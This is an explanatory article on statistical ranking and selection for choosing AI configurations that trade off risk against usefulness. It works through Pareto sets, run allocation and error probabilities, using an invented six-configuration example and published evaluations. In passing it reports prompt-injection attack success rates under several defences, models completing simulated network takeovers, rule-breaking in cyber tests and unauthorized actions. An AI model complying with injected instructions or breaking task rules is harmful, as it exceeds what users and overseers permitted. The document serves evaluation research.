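# Choosing among AI configurations on risk and usefulness: multi-objective ranking and selection under noisy evaluation

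## The selection problem: several configurations, two objectives, a limited number of runs

Ranking and selection is the branch of statistics and computer simulation that studies how to choose from a short, fixed list of candidates when the only way to judge them is to try them, and repeated trials give different results. Most of the subject concerns how many trials to give each candidate. In the multi-objective version, each candidate has two or more scores, and the aim is to find all the candidates that remain sensible choices when the scores conflict.

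The candidates are AI configurations. A configuration is one AI system as a developer would deploy it, including its model, prompt, tools, safeguards and settings, so changing the safeguards creates a different configuration. A run is one trial of a configuration on a risk test, a usefulness test or both. The risk rate is the true share of risk-test runs in which the configuration shows the dangerous behavior the test is designed to detect. The failure rate is the true share of usefulness-test runs in which it fails the task. Lower is better for both. An evaluator can only estimate these rates from the shares observed in as many runs as the budget allows, and those shares vary randomly around the true rates.

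### From crop trials to simulated designs

In the 1950s, researchers in agriculture and medicine commonly tested whether several grains had the same mean yield, or several drugs the same mean effect. *History of Seeking Better Solutions, aka Simulation Optimization* (Fu and Henderson, 2017) traces ranking and selection to a 1949 complaint by the statistician Paulson that such tests left open what to do after rejecting equality. Bechhofer (1954) and Gupta (1956) gave the first procedures with a provable guarantee that the chosen candidate is the best one, or that a chosen subset contains it.

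Bechhofer's procedure is simple enough to state in full. Assume bell-shaped (normal) results with the same known variance $\sigma^2$ for every candidate. Choose an *indifference zone* $\delta$, the smallest difference worth detecting. Give every candidate

$$n = \left\lceil \frac{2h^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \right\rceil$$

trials and pick the best average. The constant $h$ depends on the number of candidates and the error you will tolerate; for two candidates and a 5% error it is 1.645. The $\delta^2$ in the denominator is what hurts. A pass-or-fail result with a rate near 0.10 has a variance of about 0.09, so telling apart two risk rates that differ by 0.02 takes about 1,200 runs of each configuration, and a difference of 0.01 takes about 4,900.

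The methods moved into computer simulation later. Hong, Fan and Luo (2021), in *Review on Ranking and Selection*, date the change to the 1990s, when computing became cheap enough for analysts to compare simulated factories or supply chains instead of fields of wheat. Simulated results arrive one after another, which made it natural to look at the data so far before choosing what to simulate next. The early procedures could handle only about ten candidates within a reasonable budget, according to Fu and Henderson, and later ones handle thousands or more. What has not changed is that every candidate on the list gets at least some trials. (Machine-learning researchers study nearly the same problem as "best-arm identification". They usually assume bounded results, or results with similarly thin tails, where the simulation literature assumes normal ones.)

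### Ordering is cheaper than measuring

The choice among configurations depends only on the order of their rates, so estimating every rate precisely wastes runs. According to *Ordinal Optimization* (2013), in the Encyclopedia of Operations Research and Management Science, noisy measurements reveal the correct order exponentially faster than they yield precise values.

If two configurations have risk rates of 0.02 and 0.25, the standard error on the higher rate is about 0.06 after 50 runs of each, which is large for a rate of 0.25. Yet the chance that the riskier configuration looks no riskier than the other is already below 1 in 5,000. With 200 runs of each, the standard error is half as large, and the chance of a wrong order is below one in a billion. In general, with $n$ runs of each configuration, the error of an estimate shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, while the chance of a wrong order shrinks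 roughly like $e^{-\lambda n}$, where $\lambda$ is the decay rate.

However, $\lambda$ depends on the gap between the rates. For rates of 0.10 and 0.11 it is tiny, so ordering them takes about as many runs as measuring them. Most of the runs in a selection problem are therefore needed for close comparisons, and a good procedure has to identify which comparisons are close.

### Dominance and the Pareto set

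When configurations are scored on both risk and usefulness, there is usually no single best candidate, as there would be with one score, barring ties. Safeguards that lower the risk rate may also make a configuration refuse legitimate tasks or do them badly, so the safest configuration is often not the most useful one, and other configurations offer compromises between the two.

One configuration *dominates* another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. If $g_1(s)$ is the risk rate of configuration $s$ and $g_2(s)$ is its failure rate, then $s$ dominates $t$ when $g_1(s)\le g_1(t)$ and $g_2(s)\le g_2(t)$, with at least one inequality strict. The *Pareto set* contains every configuration that no other candidate dominates. Hong and colleagues instead require a dominating candidate to be better on all objectives, which *An Introduction to Multiobjective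 Simulation Optimization* (Hunter, Applegate and colleagues, 2019) calls strict dominance. The difference matters only when two candidates tie exactly on some score.

The following example is invented, and so are its numbers. A developer has six configurations with these true rates:

| Configuration | Risk rate | Failure rate | Configurations that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.40 | none |
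| B | 0.06 | 0.28 | none |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | none |
| D | 0.12 | 0.30 | B, C, E |
| E | 0.11 | 0.22 | C |
| F | 0.25 | 0.18 | none |

We can find the Pareto set by sorting the configurations from lowest to highest risk rate and keeping each one whose failure rate is lower than any before it. A comes first, so it stays. B lowers the failure rate from 0.40 to 0.28, and C lowers it to 0.20, so both stay. E, at 0.22, is worse than C on both objectives and drops out, as does D at 0.30. F has by far the highest risk rate but also the lowest failure rate, 0.18, so no other configuration dominates it. The Pareto set is A, B, C and F.

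D and E are both excluded, but the case against D is stronger. B, C and E each dominate D, so an evaluator who misjudges one of these comparisons can still exclude D based on another. Only C dominates E, by 0.01 on risk and 0.02 on failure.

The Pareto set leaves out configurations that a developer can reject without weighing risk against usefulness. Hunter and colleagues quote the operations researcher Rosenthal: "a rational person would never deliberately select a dominated point". This holds at least for the objectives considered, but if D were much cheaper to operate than B, C and E, cost would be a third objective and D might belong in the set. A configuration in the set is not necessarily a good choice. F is in it, but its risk rate is two and a half times C's in exchange for a failure rate two percentage points lower, a trade many developers would refuse. A developer could also set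 a risk limit or a weighting in advance to find a single winner, but the result would depend on who chose the limit or weights.

### What the evaluator has to decide

The evaluator does not have the table, only rates estimated from some number of runs. From these, the evaluator builds an estimated Pareto set by going down the list in the same way. This set can leave out a configuration that belongs (false exclusion) or include one that doesn't (false inclusion). *Multi-objective Ranking and Selection* (Applegate, Feldman and colleagues, 2019) counts any difference between the estimated and the true set as a misclassification. It attributes nearly all the difficulty to dividing the runs among the configurations, since sorting them by their estimates is easy.

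There are $r$ configurations and a budget of $n$ runs. An *allocation* is a list of shares $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_r$ that add up to 1, so that configuration $s$ gets $\alpha_s n$ runs. The problem is to choose the shares that minimize the misclassification probability, $P(\hat{\mathcal P}\neq\mathcal P)$, where $\mathcal P$ is the true Pareto set and $\hat{\mathcal P}$ the estimated one. In most of this literature, each run yields all the scores at once.

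That is the *fixed-budget* form, in which the evaluator sets the number of runs in advance and the procedure minimizes the probability of error with that number of runs. In the *fixed-confidence* form, which simulation papers usually call fixed precision, the evaluator sets the permitted error probability, say 5%, and the procedure continues until it can meet that limit, using as few runs as possible.

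A procedure with a limited number of runs cannot meet a fixed-confidence guarantee when two configurations are nearly tied, however desirable that guarantee may seem for judging dangerous capabilities. If the two differ very slightly on one score, the data look almost the same whichever is truly ahead, so the procedure will name a given configuration about equally often in both cases. It therefore cannot name that configuration at least 95% of the time when it is ahead and at most 5% of the time when it is behind. Bechhofer's indifference zone, the classic remedy, restricts the guarantee to differences of at least $\delta$. Even then, Fu and Henderson note, such procedures usually exceed the guaranteed accuracy by a wide margin, so they use more runs than they need.

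Fixed-budget procedures avoid that problem, but Hong and colleagues point out that they don't bound the error probability. They usually guarantee only *consistency*, meaning that the selection converges to the right answer as the budget grows without limit, which is little help to someone with 600 runs. Still, an evaluator with a release date and a fixed allotment of computing time has to work within a fixed budget, whether or not that is the better approach, and most multi-objective procedures are designed for this case.

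### Equal allocation and what it wastes

The obvious allocation gives every configuration the same number of runs. It needs no pilot data or formula, and nobody can accuse the evaluator of favouring a candidate. Applegate and colleagues observe that the misclassification probability falls to zero as the budget grows under this or any other scheme that gives each candidate a positive share. They nevertheless call such schemes naïve because the probability tends to fall slowly.

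Suppose each of the six configurations gets 500 runs, 3,000 in all, and each run yields both scores, which are unrelated. The chance that B wrongly appears to dominate A is then below 1 in 1,000, and the chance is even smaller for every other configuration. But more than 40% of the time, C does not beat E on both estimated rates, which usually lets E into the estimated set, and about one time in five C wrongly appears to dominate F. Equal allocation would give A 100 of the next 600 runs, though they could hardly change the result. The comparisons that still need evidence involve C, E and F, which together would get only half of the new runs.

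An evaluator who knew the true rates could move A's runs to where they matter, but the runs are needed only because those rates are unknown.

### The common skeleton

Nearly all the adaptive procedures get round this circularity in the same way. They estimate the rates roughly, act as if the estimates were true, and correct course as more data come in:

1. Pilot. Give every configuration the same small number of runs.
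2. Estimate. Compute each configuration's average scores and their variability, and form the estimated Pareto set.
3. Reallocate. Use the estimates to work out how the next batch of runs should be divided.
4. Run the batch and return to the estimates.
5. Stop when the budget is gone, or, in a fixed-confidence procedure, when the evidence passes a set threshold. Report the estimated Pareto set.

The procedures differ mainly in how they reallocate runs. The best-known rule for a single objective is optimal computing budget allocation (OCBA). Among the candidates that currently look inferior, it assigns runs in proportion to $(\sigma_i/d_i)^2$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of candidate $i$'s results and $d_i$ is its distance from the apparent best. If risk were the only objective in the example, A would be best, with B behind it by 0.04 and F by 0.23. The rule would then give B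 about ten times as many runs as F, because F is so far behind that a few runs are enough to show it is worse. In the version that Hong and colleagues set out, the evaluator recomputes the targets for the enlarged budget at every round and gives more runs to each candidate below its target, but cannot reassign runs already used on the wrong candidate.

How many runs this saves depends on the case. Lee, Chew and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Simulation Models*, tested an early multi-objective procedure on five simulated designs with three objectives. For each design in the reported set, they required the probabilities that each other design dominates it to have a low sum. With the true means known, equal allocation needed 550 runs to meet this standard, and the best fixed allocation found by exhaustive search needed 400. The sequential procedure,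 which had to estimate the means, stopped after an average of 297 runs over 20 repetitions. In a test with 25 designs, it needed about half as many runs as a sequential version of equal allocation.

The sequential procedure doesn't have the true means, yet oddly it beats the best allocation for someone who does. Lee and colleagues suggest that it gains by using information from earlier steps. That is probably part of the reason, but the individual repetitions hint that chance also plays a part. Their totals range from 39 runs to 638. In the repetition that ended after 39, three of the five designs had received only five runs each. That leaves a standard error of about 4 on their averages, while the true values on the first objective differ by only 4 between the best design and the worst. A procedure that stops when its estimates look decisive will sometimes stop because they look decisive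 by chance, and the average of 297 runs includes those cases. Lee and colleagues also gave the procedure the number of designs in the Pareto set, which no evaluator of real configurations would know.

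## What risk and usefulness runs measure for AI configurations

A run of a simulated design normally gives a number for every objective, while a run of an AI configuration usually gives a yes or no for only one. A run of an AI configuration can use anything from a second of computing to a hundred million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

### Published comparisons

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 language models on four sets of prompts and collected over 7.1 million responses, about 340,000 per model. Other language models labelled each response as a refusal, safe or unsafe. The *harmful compliance rate* is the share of toxic prompts that received an unsafe response, so it is a risk rate. The *over-refusal rate* is the share of harmless prompts that the model refused. It is a narrow failure rate, because a bad answer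 to a harmless prompt does not count as a failure.

These are the rates for five of the models on one prompt set, OR-Bench:

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | Models in this table that dominate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.00% | 9.47% | none |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.16% | 0.80% | none |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.30% | 11.12% | Falcon, Qwen |
| Airavata-7B | 11.70% | 40.70% | Falcon, Qwen, Llama |
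| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 29.71% | 0.26% | none |

Unlike Airavata and DeepSeek, Falcon is hard to place. It refuses far more harmless prompts than Qwen, and Qwen would dominate it if not for Falcon's lower harmful compliance, an advantage of only one or two responses per thousand toxic prompts. The paper's table has no intervals. Al Hasan and Biswas also found that their two judges agreed well on refusals but differed substantially on what counts as harmful. When the gap is this small, that disagreement is a bigger worry than sampling noise.

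Their models always output the most probable next token, so repeating a prompt should give the same answer. All the randomness comes from which prompts the test contains. An evaluator who wants more runs of such a configuration needs new prompts.

Other comparisons hold the task set fixed and vary the safeguards. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compares safeguards against *prompt injection*, an attack that puts instructions in text an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. The attack success rate was 17.5% with no safeguard, 2.5% with CaMeL, 7.5% with DeBERTa, 7.5% with PromptArmor, 17.5% with SecAlign and 20% with MELON. Task completion was 27.5% with CaMeL, 40% with DeBERTa and 90% with PromptArmor.

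All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, as they would be with 40 test cases. In that case, 7.5% means three successful attacks, with an exact 95% interval of about 2% to 20%, which includes every other attack rate in the comparison. Task completion is 16 cases with DeBERTa and 36 with PromptArmor, a gap too large to plausibly be due to chance. PromptArmor therefore dominates DeBERTa on the observed rates, though not strictly, because the two tie on risk. Such ties are common between estimates from 40 cases, although true rates are rarely exactly equal.

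A second set of attacks in the same study, taken from an existing benchmark, failed against every configuration. An evaluator who had used only those attacks would have found all six configurations tied on risk, so the Pareto set would have depended only on usefulness.

Larger samples can distinguish configurations with similar attack success rates. *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* (2025) reports task completion and attack success for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, under various defences. On its extended tasks, the five attack success rates, with 95% intervals, are 11.4% (±0.7), 10.3% (±0.6), 7.3% (±1.1), 1.5% (±0.4) and 1.0% (±0.2). The top two intervals overlap, as do the bottom two, but the rates in each pair differ by a little over two standard errors if the estimates are independent, so the whole order is probably right. On the original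 tasks, two of the five settings had an attack success rate of 0%, and more runs would not separate them if both rates stayed at zero.

### What a dangerous-capability run costs

Few public results give a dangerous capability as a rate over repeated full-length runs. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports such a rate for Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, which attempted a simulated attack on a company network ten times. The attack has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. The model completed all 32 steps in 3 of the 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt.

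Three successes in ten attempts give a rate of 30%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 65%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later completed the same attack in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. If the true rates were 0.30 and 0.20, ranking the two models with a 5% chance of error would take about 100 attempts each by Bechhofer's formula. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, so this could use ten billion tokens per model.

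The only dollar estimate for these attempts is rough. The blogger Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, estimates that a complete attack costs $2,900 to $3,500, with three or four attempts per success. That is roughly $1,000 per attempt, or $100,000 for the 100 attempts above, though Bowley assumes that Mythos Preview's attempts resemble an earlier model's.

An evaluator can learn more from each expensive attempt by counting partial progress. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the 32 steps of this attack into nine milestones and scores each attempt by how far it gets. Unlike a pass-or-fail result, these scores can distinguish between two failed attempts. But they measure progress towards a takeover, and a configuration that regularly reaches step 22 may not be close to finishing.

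Short question-and-answer tests are at the other extreme. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* (2024) reports that trying 205 prompts on 784 school mathematics problems with a small model takes 78 hours on a graphics processor. That is about 160,000 runs at under two seconds each. When the usefulness test is of this kind and the risk test is a network attack, it makes little sense to count their runs together, and an evaluator will want to set the number for each test separately.

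Even the number of runs can mislead, because evaluators usually run each configuration several times on each task. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports how often five models broke the rules in AISI's cyber tests: 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475), 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. AISI's suite has 95 tasks, so 475 is what five runs of each would give. Results on the same task tend to agree, and $n$ runs with $m$ on each task carry only as much information as

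$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, where $\rho$ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. If $\rho$ were 0.5, the 475 runs would be worth about 158. Suppose all five models had 475 runs. Treated as independent, those runs would put the highest and lowest rates about three standard errors apart, but with the correction the distance falls below two. No pair of neighbours is two standard errors apart in either case. (Using identical tasks for every model recovers some of the loss, because a task that tempts all the models to cheat has less effect on the differences between them.)

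### Risk and usefulness from different tests

Most evaluators measure risk and usefulness on different material. In Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, the harmful compliance rate comes from toxic prompts and the over-refusal rate from harmless ones, so no single response contributes to both. The network attack measures only risk, so a developer would have to pair it with an unrelated test, such as one of office work or programming. Each configuration then has two run counts and two separate sources of error.

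Some agent tests are an exception because a single run yields both a risk score and a usefulness score. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) counts successful attacks among the runs in which the agent also completed its original task. The two scores may be related within a run, for instance because an agent that breaks down early neither finishes the task nor carries out the attack.

Separate tests also make it easier for coverage to become uneven. *INFUSE* (2026), a prompt-injection benchmark, has 26,220 attack runs for 19 models, an average of 1,380 per model. Its tasks differ in how many models have attack runs on them (12 to 19) and in how many runs they have (314 to 742), and one model has no usefulness baseline. If one configuration faced easier attacks than another, the difference in their observed rates would partly reflect the attacks. Adaptive allocation could make this worse. A procedure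 that gives a configuration 200 more runs should draw them from the same mix of tasks as before, or it will change what it is estimating.

### How many candidates are dominated

The number of configurations in the Pareto set depends on how risk and usefulness vary together across the candidates. Suppose first that they are unrelated. Sort $r$ configurations by risk rate, as in the method for finding the set. The $k$-th one belongs if its failure rate is the lowest of the first $k$, which has probability $1/k$. The expected size of the set is therefore

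$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1r,$$

which is 2.45 for six configurations and about 3.6 for 21. If the safest configuration were also the most useful, the set would shrink to one. If every gain in safety cost some usefulness, all $r$ configurations would belong. The invented example, with four of six in the set, lies between the unrelated case and this last one.

Published results differ on how strongly safety and usefulness trade off. Across Al Hasan and Biswas's 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were essentially uncorrelated (−0.03). *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares different ways of training models and finds a strong negative relation between safety and helpfulness ($R^2=0.77$), with no clear Pareto improvements. Even training for both at once only gave another point on the same downward line. This discrepancy is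 not surprising, since the 21 models come from many developers, some of whom are better at combining safety with usefulness, while the training study made different trade-offs from a common starting point. A developer who compares several safeguard settings for one model is probably in a situation closer to the training study's, and should expect few candidates to be Pareto-dominated.

In *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026), a national-security and public-safety benchmark adapted to Korea, no model combined a harmful compliance score below 15% with an over-refusal score below 2%. One Korean model, Solar Open, had low harmful compliance but the highest over-refusal of all, about 19%, while three others had high harmful compliance and low over-refusal.

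General capability is another reason for a large Pareto set. Many dangerous-capability tests instruct the system to do the dangerous thing and record whether it can. A model that is better at programming than its predecessor will tend to do better both at useful programming and at breaking into networks. It then has a lower failure rate but a higher risk rate, so neither model dominates the other. The security company Irregular compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% to 63% on the easy challenges and from 15% to 30% on the medium ones.

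Yet the newer model looks safer on a different kind of risk test. According to OpenAI, its developer, Astra resists prompt injection significantly better than Sol and is significantly less likely to take destructive or unauthorized actions in ordinary computer work. These tests measure what the system tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. Astra might well dominate Sol if an evaluator used them as the risk objective, but it could not if the evaluator used the attack tests. The evaluator therefore settles much of the answer by choosing the risk test, before deciding how to allocate runs.

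### Weak elicitation

*Elicitation* is an evaluator's effort to bring out what a system can do, through its prompts, tools and token limit. When elicitation is too weak, the configuration fails at dangerous tasks it could have completed, so its measured risk rate is too low.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the network attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator with one billion tokens to spend on Mythos Preview could run 100 attempts capped at 10 million tokens each, or 10 attempts capped at 100 million. The first plan would presumably produce 100 failures, and the evaluator could conclude with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 3%. AISI followed the second plan and got 3 successes in 10. The first plan would give a much narrower confidence interval, but around a success rate that is too low because the cap is too small for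 the task.

If a test elicits only a share $q_s$ of the dangerous behavior that a thorough test of configuration $s$ would find, the observed rate converges to $q_s\,g_1(s)$ instead of $g_1(s)$ as runs are added. When $q_s$ has the same value $q$ for every configuration, the order of the risk rates and the Pareto set don't change. But the gaps between the rates shrink, so finding the order takes roughly $1/q$ times as many runs when the rates are low. The observed rates also understate the risk, so comparing them with a fixed safety limit is too lenient.

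The problem is more serious when $q_s$ differs between configurations, and there is evidence that it does. AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget. One measure is the length of cyber task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from around 40 minutes to around 4 hours when the budget increased from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A low token cap therefore leads to the greatest underestimates for the newest models, which also tend to be the most useful.

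Configuration F in the invented example is such a candidate, with the lowest failure rate (0.18) and the highest risk rate (0.25). Suppose the risk test brings out a third of F's dangerous behavior and all of the other configurations'. F's measured risk rate is then about 0.083, below C's 0.10, so F seems to beat C on both objectives. The developer would then discard C in favor of a much riskier configuration. With 500 runs of each configuration on each test, F wrongly appears to dominate C about two times in three, and with 5,000 runs it does so more than 99 times in 100.

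Token caps can bias usefulness scores too. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a health-care test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. The size of the bias therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and if risk and usefulness are measured with separate tests, it may affect only one of them. The practical remedy is to raise the budget until scores stop rising, but this makes each run more expensive and so allows fewer runs.

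### Pareto-set procedures in AI evaluation

The first uses of these methods on language models dealt with a single score. *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation* proposes using fewer runs on prompts that do badly and more on promising ones. *Budgeted Prompt-Set Expansion and Refinement for Language Models via Simulation Optimization* (2024) compares methods for choosing prompts, including OCBA.

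Several papers from 2026 look for a whole Pareto set. Xue, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Aware Multi-Objective Bandits*, treat each combination of model, prompt and settings as a candidate and score it on accuracy and speed. In each round, their fixed-budget procedure accepts or rejects the configuration with the clearest case, then divides the remaining budget among the others. They tested it by replaying stored results for 14 configurations, 500 times on each of two question sets. At the largest budget, it identified the wrong set in 0.4% of replays on school mathematics, compared with 2.6% for equal allocation, and in 14.8% on a test of physical common sense, compared with 27.0%. Equal allocation was competitive at the smallest budgets, where early decisions rest on very noisy estimates.

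The procedure also takes into account that some configurations cost more to run. Doing so seems to have contributed little. A version that ignored costs had error rates of 0.6% and 16.4%, and the first is only one replay in 500 above the full procedure's 0.4%. Xue and colleagues had 108 and 132 configurations available but used 14, because the full lists contained so many ties and near-ties.

In *Beyond Scalar Leaderboards*, Shan, Ai and Ren (2026) use fixed confidence and a different kind of data, in which people see two anonymous answers and choose the better one. Their procedure compares each undecided model with random opponents on each skill, and stops sampling a model once its status is clear. In tests that replayed votes from three public datasets, it needed 4 to 17 times fewer comparisons than the same procedure without early removal. The largest reduction they report is 301-fold,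 but that is against the weakest of their three baselines, and against another the reduction was as small as 1.2-fold. All the methods found the right set in every trial, although a 5% error rate was allowed, so they all probably used more comparisons than necessary.

These savings may not carry over to risk and usefulness. In the largest of the three datasets, only 3 of 35 models belonged to the Pareto set on five skills. If the skills had been unrelated, more than 20 would have belonged, so strong models were evidently strong at most things. Removing candidates early helps when some are much easier to classify than others. It saved almost nothing in Shan and colleagues' simulations where all the dominated models were equally difficult to classify, and it could save just as little when configurations lie close to one trade-off line.

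*Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) applies elimination to prompts for summarizing news. The prompts selected by elimination generally cover a larger area of good score combinations than those found by uniform evaluation. None of these studies has a risk objective, and no published application seems to have one.

The closest tool on the risk side handles one score at a time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes optstop, a program that ends an evaluation once the estimated performance is precise enough or has stopped changing. It requests more data when the success rate seems to be below 1%, because the purpose of a danger test may be to find a single rare success. In trials it saved 57% to 97% of the planned runs. However, the plan was generous. *Knowing When to Stop*, the paper behind the program, describes 200 test items with ten repetitions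 of each, and AISI acknowledges that the savings would be smaller with a leaner plan. The stopping rules are based on the precision of each estimate, not on comparisons between configurations. In the invented example they would give D about as many runs as E, although only E's exclusion is in doubt.

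## How the estimated Pareto set can be wrong

The estimated Pareto set can omit a configuration that belongs (false exclusion) or keep one that doesn't (false inclusion). These errors arise in opposite ways, so a score that is too high or too low by chance can prevent one error but cause the other.

### One rival or every rival

Noise falsely excludes a Pareto-optimal configuration if it makes even one rival look at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. To be falsely included, a dominated configuration must look better than each rival on at least one objective.

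Let $\hat g_k(s)$ be the estimated rate of configuration $s$ on objective $k$, and let $\mathcal P$ be the true Pareto set. Leaving aside exact ties between estimates, Applegate and colleagues define the two errors as

$$\text{exclusion}=\bigcup_{i\in\mathcal P}\ \bigcup_{i'\in\mathcal P,\ i'\neq i}\ \bigcap_{k}\ \{\hat g_k(i')\le \hat g_k(i)\},$$

$$\text{inclusion}=\bigcup_{j\notin\mathcal P}\ \bigcap_{i\in\mathcal P}\ \bigcup_{k}\ \{\hat g_k(j)\le \hat g_k(i)\}.$$

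Here $\bigcup$ means that at least one of the listed events happens and $\bigcap$ that all of them do.

Both formulas include only rivals from the true Pareto set, but a dominated configuration can also wrongly exclude a member of that set. Suppose a dominated configuration E appears to dominate C, which is in the true set. If some member of the true set appears to dominate E, it also appears to dominate C, and the first formula detects the error. If no member does, E is a false inclusion, which the second formula detects. Together, the formulas therefore detect every wrong set, although they may not identify every error in it.

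Adding a candidate gives every other configuration one more rival that could appear to dominate it. This makes configurations that belong in the Pareto set more likely to be wrongly excluded, and those that don't belong less likely to be wrongly included. Adding an objective has the opposite effect, because a rival must then look at least as good on one more score, and a dominated configuration has one more score on which it might look better by chance.

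### The example with 200 runs on each test

Suppose that each of the six configurations gets 200 risk runs and 200 separate usefulness runs, for 2,400 runs in all, and that the estimated rates are independent and approximately normal.

C truly dominates E, by 0.01 on risk and 0.02 on failure. The standard error of the difference in risk is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10\times0.90+0.11\times0.89}{200}}\approx 0.031,$$

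so C comes out ahead on risk with probability $\Phi(0.01/0.031)\approx0.63$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. On failure the standard error is 0.041 and the probability is 0.69. C has to be ahead on both, which happens with probability $0.63\times0.69\approx0.43$. The other 57% of the time, C does not exclude E.

The other configurations rarely exclude E when C does not. E nearly always beats A on failure and F on risk, and it beats B on failure about 92% of the time. The occasional exclusions by B or D lower the probability that E enters the estimated set to about 0.53.

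F belongs in the Pareto set because its failure rate is 0.02 below C's. C's risk rate is so much lower than F's that C excludes F from the estimated set whenever C's estimated failure rate is also lower, which happens with probability 0.305. E, B and D can exclude F too, so the total probability that F is wrongly excluded is about 0.37.

C's usefulness score affects both errors. If C scores above its true usefulness, it is more likely to exclude E, which is correct, but also more likely to exclude F, which is an error. A score below its true usefulness makes both exclusions less likely. Overall, the estimated set is wrong roughly three times in four.

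### The price of a near-tie

For two configurations with pass-or-fail results and a one-sided error probability of 1%, Bechhofer's formula calls for about

$$n=\frac{2.326^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

runs of each configuration. For the risk rates of C and E, that is about 10,200 runs each. Their failure rates are further apart and need about 4,500 each. At the rough figure of $1,000 per attempt that Bowley's estimates imply for the simulated network attack, the risk comparison alone would cost about $20 million.

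If E's risk rate were 0.101 instead of 0.11, the comparison would take nearly a million runs of each, and the evaluator would learn only which of two almost equally risky configurations is slightly safer. *Bi-objective Ranking and Selection Using Stochastic Kriging* (Rojas Gonzalez, Branke and Van Nieuwenhuyse, 2022) notes more generally that nearly identical candidates can require an extremely large budget to tell apart, and that the difference probably doesn't matter to the person choosing.

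One answer is an indifference zone like Bechhofer's. *Application of Multi-Objective Simulation-Optimization Techniques to Inventory Management Problems* (Lee, Teng and colleagues, 2005) compares 25 stock-keeping policies and treats any improvement of less than 0.01 in the rate of unfilled orders as insignificant. Whether a difference of 0.01 in the rate of a dangerous behavior is negligible depends on the behavior.

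Exact ties are worse, and most of the theory assumes they don't occur. *SCORE Allocations for Bi-objective Ranking and Selection* (Feldman and Hunter, 2018) requires every configuration in the Pareto set to differ from every other candidate on both objectives. *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Multi-Objective Ranking and Selection under Bernoulli Distribution* (Zhao, Jin and Lee, 2022) covers pass-or-fail results and requires only that no two candidates have identical rates on all objectives. It rules out such ties because a procedure could otherwise spend its whole budget trying to tell identical candidates apart.

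The weaker assumption still leaves a problem. Suppose C and E both had a risk rate of 0.10, with C still the more useful. C would truly dominate E, but E would come out ahead on risk about half the time, however many runs the evaluator added. The probability of a false inclusion would therefore stay near one half. (If both rates were exactly zero, there would be no such trouble. Both estimates would always be zero, and usefulness would decide.)

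### An index for each configuration

The probabilities above come from the true rates, which an evaluator doesn't know. *Integration of Statistical Selection with Search Mechanism for Solving Multiobjective Simulation-Optimization Problems* (Lee, Chew and Teng, 2006) instead uses a Bayesian approach, which treats the observed averages as fixed and the true scores as uncertain. With little prior knowledge, each true score has approximately a normal distribution around its observed average, with variance $\sigma^2/N$ after $N$ runs.

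If the scores are independent, the probability that configuration $j$ dominates configuration $i$ is the product, over the objectives, of the probabilities that $j$ is at least as good as $i$. The *performance index* of $i$ is then

$$\psi_i=\prod_{j\neq i}\bigl[1-P(j\text{ dominates }i)\bigr].$$

A value near 1 means that $i$ probably belongs to the Pareto set, and a value near 0 that some rival probably dominates it. (The 2004 procedure by Lee and colleagues uses the same symbol for the sum of the probabilities of being dominated, so there a *low* value is good.)

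The index leads to two error measures for a selected set $S$:

$$ae_1=\sum_{i\notin S}\psi_i,\qquad ae_2=\sum_{i\in S}(1-\psi_i).$$

The first adds up the evidence that omitted configurations belong in the Pareto set, and the second adds up the evidence that included configurations don't. The 2006 paper presents the first as an upper bound on the probability of wrongly excluding at least one configuration, and the second as an upper bound on the probability of wrongly including at least one.

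Suppose that after 200 runs on each test, the observed rates happen to equal the true rates. The table gives each configuration's index and the probability of misclassifying it when the true rates are known and the estimates are random.

| Configuration | Rival most likely to dominate it | $\psi$ | Probability of misclassifying it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (0.02) | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| B | C (0.07) | 0.89 | 0.10 |
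| C | E (0.12) | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| D | C (0.73) | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| E | C (0.43) | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| F | C (0.305) | 0.58 | 0.37 |

If the evaluator selects A, B, C and F, then $ae_1=0.04+0.52\approx0.55$ and $ae_2=0.02+0.11+0.14+0.42\approx0.69$. Nearly all of $ae_1$ comes from E and most of $ae_2$ comes from F, so the index shows that E and F need more runs.

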